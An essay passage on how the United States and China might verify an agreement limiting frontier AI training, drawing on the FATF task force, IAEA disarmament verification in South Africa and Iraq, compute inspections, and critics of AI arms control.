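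In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), Wagman's main evidence that such a system can work is the task force, which combined shared standards, expert reviews of each country and real consequences for those that fell short. According to Wagman, it changed behaviour on a large scale without decades of treaty ratification, and more than 120 countries have adopted its framework for cryptocurrencies. Wagman prefers finance to nuclear weapons as a model for AI because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure, just as banks handle money.

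The task force avoided ratification but was still slow. Governments founded it in 1989, and it published its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000. Its lists work because banks become wary of listed countries, but that threat is much weaker against the world's two largest economies. Wagman argues that a wider coalition, such as the G20, would have to put pressure on both.

### Inspectors in place of unfinished equipment

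The overlap in the schedule depends on inspectors being useful before the equipment is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey of the options, rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" and cites earlier work that found no technological obstacle to periodic visits to data centres. The strictest audits, which would combine surprise visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Ordinary visits also take a lot of labour, and nobody is watching between them.

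The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a country to switch off any group of chips if inspectors cannot tell whether it is doing forbidden work. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stay off, which is much easier than working out what running chips are computing. Each improvement in verification would let countries use more of their chips, giving them a reason to help develop it. But until the equipment was ready, companies and hospitals might lose computing that they had been using lawfully. The rule reduces the risk from unfinished verification technology, but at a large economic cost that few governments would accept unless they were already alarmed about AI.

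Diplomats can overlap their work too. Negotiators may not know in advance how well prepared the world must be before it relaxes a limit on AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) therefore suggests an agreement in two stages, in which restrictions take effect at the start and the parties work out the conditions for easing them while they are in force. Governments used the opposite order to protect the ozone layer, adopting the Vienna Convention in 1985 without binding limits on harmful emissions and adding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. The paper argues that AI moves too fast for that approach, and that experience with the restrictions would help negotiators write better terms. But governments would have to accept the first stage without knowing when it would end, which demands more trust at the outset.

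### Checking the past in South Africa

Inspectors can sometimes save time by examining what a state did before they arrived. South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices and began a seventh. In February 1990 its president, F. W. de Klerk, ordered technicians to dismantle them. By September 1991 they had melted down the enriched uranium and returned it to the country's civilian atomic energy corporation. South Africa then accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material but did not mention the weapons in its first declaration. De Klerk disclosed them in March 1993, and the government offered inspectors access to every site connected with the programme.

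The inspectors had not seen anyone build or dismantle the weapons, but they could check how much weapons material the country had made. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal the uranium-235 in its products and waste, plus whatever stays in the equipment. Inspectors can also calculate the maximum amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced while it was running. If both results agree with the declaration, the country has probably not hidden a large stock.

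At first the figures for the pilot enrichment plant did not balance, and the IAEA team found the operating records it was initially offered insufficient. After obtaining further help, it studied many thousands of records, including those from periods when the plant was shut down, along with reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant's design. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), published less than six months after de Klerk's speech, concluded that the plant's output was consistent with the declared amount. By then inspectors had made more than 150 visits to individual sites since November 1991.

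How long the whole process took depends on what counts as the end. Kelley (2023), who carried out the field investigation of the weapons claim for the agency, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that it took only about 30 person-days, while work on the uranium accounts took hundreds.

| Step in South Africa | When |
|---|---|
| Scope of the dismantling becomes clear | Within six months |
| Agency finishes verifying the initial declaration | 1995 |
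| Special monitoring of old weapons equipment ends | 2004 |
| Agency first concludes that all nuclear material is in peaceful use | 2010 |

The 2010 date makes the process look slower than it was. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the conclusion reached that year requires an Additional Protocol, which South Africa adopted only in September 2002. Still, Kelley expects that verifying the disarmament of countries with larger programmes could take decades.

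South Africa also wanted the inspectors to succeed. They had worked in the country for 16 months before the disclosure, and the Belfer Center account notes that their September 1992 report did not mention any sign of a weapons programme. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded discussions among former inspectors, distinguishes the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. Inspectors can check a correct declaration against records fairly quickly, but they need much longer to show that nothing is missing from it.

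Even a helpful government can destroy evidence. South African officials finished shredding most of the weapons documents the day before de Klerk's speech, so inspectors had to compare surviving log books with brief handwritten lists of dismantled parts. Kelley's first lesson from the case is that nobody should destroy evidence before experts have analysed it thoroughly. The IAEA also lost its own files on the daily work in South Africa in the late 1990s and shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008.

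Inspectors have less to examine with AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that they would find no physical traces in a data centre that distinguish permitted from prohibited computing. A chip used in a banned training run looks like any other. Electricity bills and chip purchases could give inspectors a rough upper limit on total computing, much as the plant's capacity did for uranium, but only reliable records could show what the computing was for.

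Companies could start keeping such records before an agreement exists. Kelley describes how inspectors in Baghdad copied the hard drives of Iraqi trading companies in 2003. A French-led team calculated a digital fingerprint of each drive, took one copy away and left another with the Iraqis under seal, so that either side could detect a later change. American and Chinese companies could now deposit similar fingerprints of their computing logs with a neutral custodian, without revealing the logs. If the two governments later allowed inspections, inspectors could sample several years of history at once. If that history replaced one of the three years of practice, the schedule would fall from 3.4 years to 2.4. The logs would show whether each country had described its past truthfully, but they could not show restraint, because no limit was in force at the time.

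The inspections in Iraq also show that good evidence may not persuade a government that has already made up its mind. Iraq cooperated closely in 2002 and 2003 in the hope of preventing a war, and the agency's team documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme. The team found that suspicious aluminium tubes were for rockets and that suspicious magnets were for loudspeakers. According to Kelley, the United States was by then clearly determined to invade. An American survey after the invasion confirmed virtually all the team's nuclear findings. Faster inspections could not have persuaded the United States much sooner, because the results were not going to change its decision.

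### Is arms control the wrong model for AI?

Some critics would reject the whole schedule. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because the same model can draft a legal document, write a fraudulent email and help to design a protein, with no change that an inspector could see. They also expect that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party let Chinese companies ignore it, which would help China catch up by slowing the United States. They would instead deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and skilled people, and they cite estimates that America's advantage could last five to ten years.

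Dodge and Hochberg's objection is strong against a treaty on how people may use AI, since lawful and forbidden uses can involve the same model. It is weaker against a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips. Their own policy depends on knowing where those chips go. They admit that some chips get past the present controls, and cite three men charged in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips. Tracking good enough to enforce their policy would also help verify a treaty. If the American advantage does last five to ten years, there would be time for the illustrative programme above, but Beijing might refuse to join it while Washington was tightening the controls. Xiao advises both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before they meet.

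R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours talks but opposes binding limits, citing two earlier treaties as warnings. The 1922 naval treaty limited battleships for about a decade, until Japan withdrew, leaving the other powers with fleets planned around limits their rival no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. The institute argues that AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage, and that nobody can tell a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules.

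The biological weapons case is a good argument against limits without verification, because that treaty has no inspection system, but it is much weaker evidence about limits with inspectors. The naval case is more troubling, since inspectors could not have kept Japan in the treaty. Japan did give two years' notice, which was useful because a battleship took years to build. An AI developer might gain a decisive lead in much less time, so a right to leave at short notice would be far more dangerous. The claim that inspectors cannot tell compliant work from a violation is probably too strong, given the experiments that distinguished training from other work by its power use. But those experiments used single chips, and the sceptics are right that nobody has shown the same in a large data centre run by a hostile government.

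### Does talking have to come first?

Others accept the idea of an agreement but think the two governments must first get used to talking. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, sees "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement", even if it is modest at first. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, proposes a working group that begins with exchanges of information that demand little of either side and moves on to technical and political cooperation. Xiao would start with named emergency contacts in each country's agencies, who could later form the basis of a crisis channel.

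None of this requires much trust. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety talks even if it does not trust China, share its best models or slow its own development. The two governments can therefore begin talks at once. Talking while engineers do the analysis would add nothing to the 3.4 years, but insisting on two years of regular meetings before the first inspection would extend the programme to five years.

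Working relationships can form faster than that once governments have agreed on a task, as they did between the American and Soviet inspectorates in 1988. Those two governments had been negotiating for decades, so the case doesn't show how governments without that history would manage. But it suggests that officials can develop much of the habit of working together while they prepare the inspections.

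### What each side would have to show

Anyone who claims that practice needs a fixed number of years would have to show that confidence grows with time itself, not just with the number of tests and disputes. They could compare inspection systems of the same age that had handled very different numbers of disputes. If governments relied on the busier systems no more than on the quiet ones, extra cases would be a poor substitute for time. But there are too few systems to make that comparison well. American opinion of Gorbachev changed within about two years, which counts against a minimum of a decade.

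Those who think governments can avoid the wait need an example of a great power that accepted a burdensome limit with only tested equipment, interim inspections and old records to rely on, while it still expected its rival to cheat if it could. South Africa does not qualify because it had already decided that it was better off without its weapons.

The joint trial suggested earlier, in which each country's engineers would try to hide training runs from the other's monitoring equipment, could settle part of the dispute with Dodge and Hochberg. If the equipment caught all of 29 independent attempts, both governments could be 95 per cent confident that it detects more than 90 per cent of attempts of that kind. If it missed many of them, the result would support the claim that inspectors cannot verify AI development.

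The trial would take months. It could not show whether either government would punish a violation, and Wagman's pact depends on that too. Washington and Beijing could find out only by agreeing on penalties for small breaches, such as a late report, and imposing them when a breach occurred.
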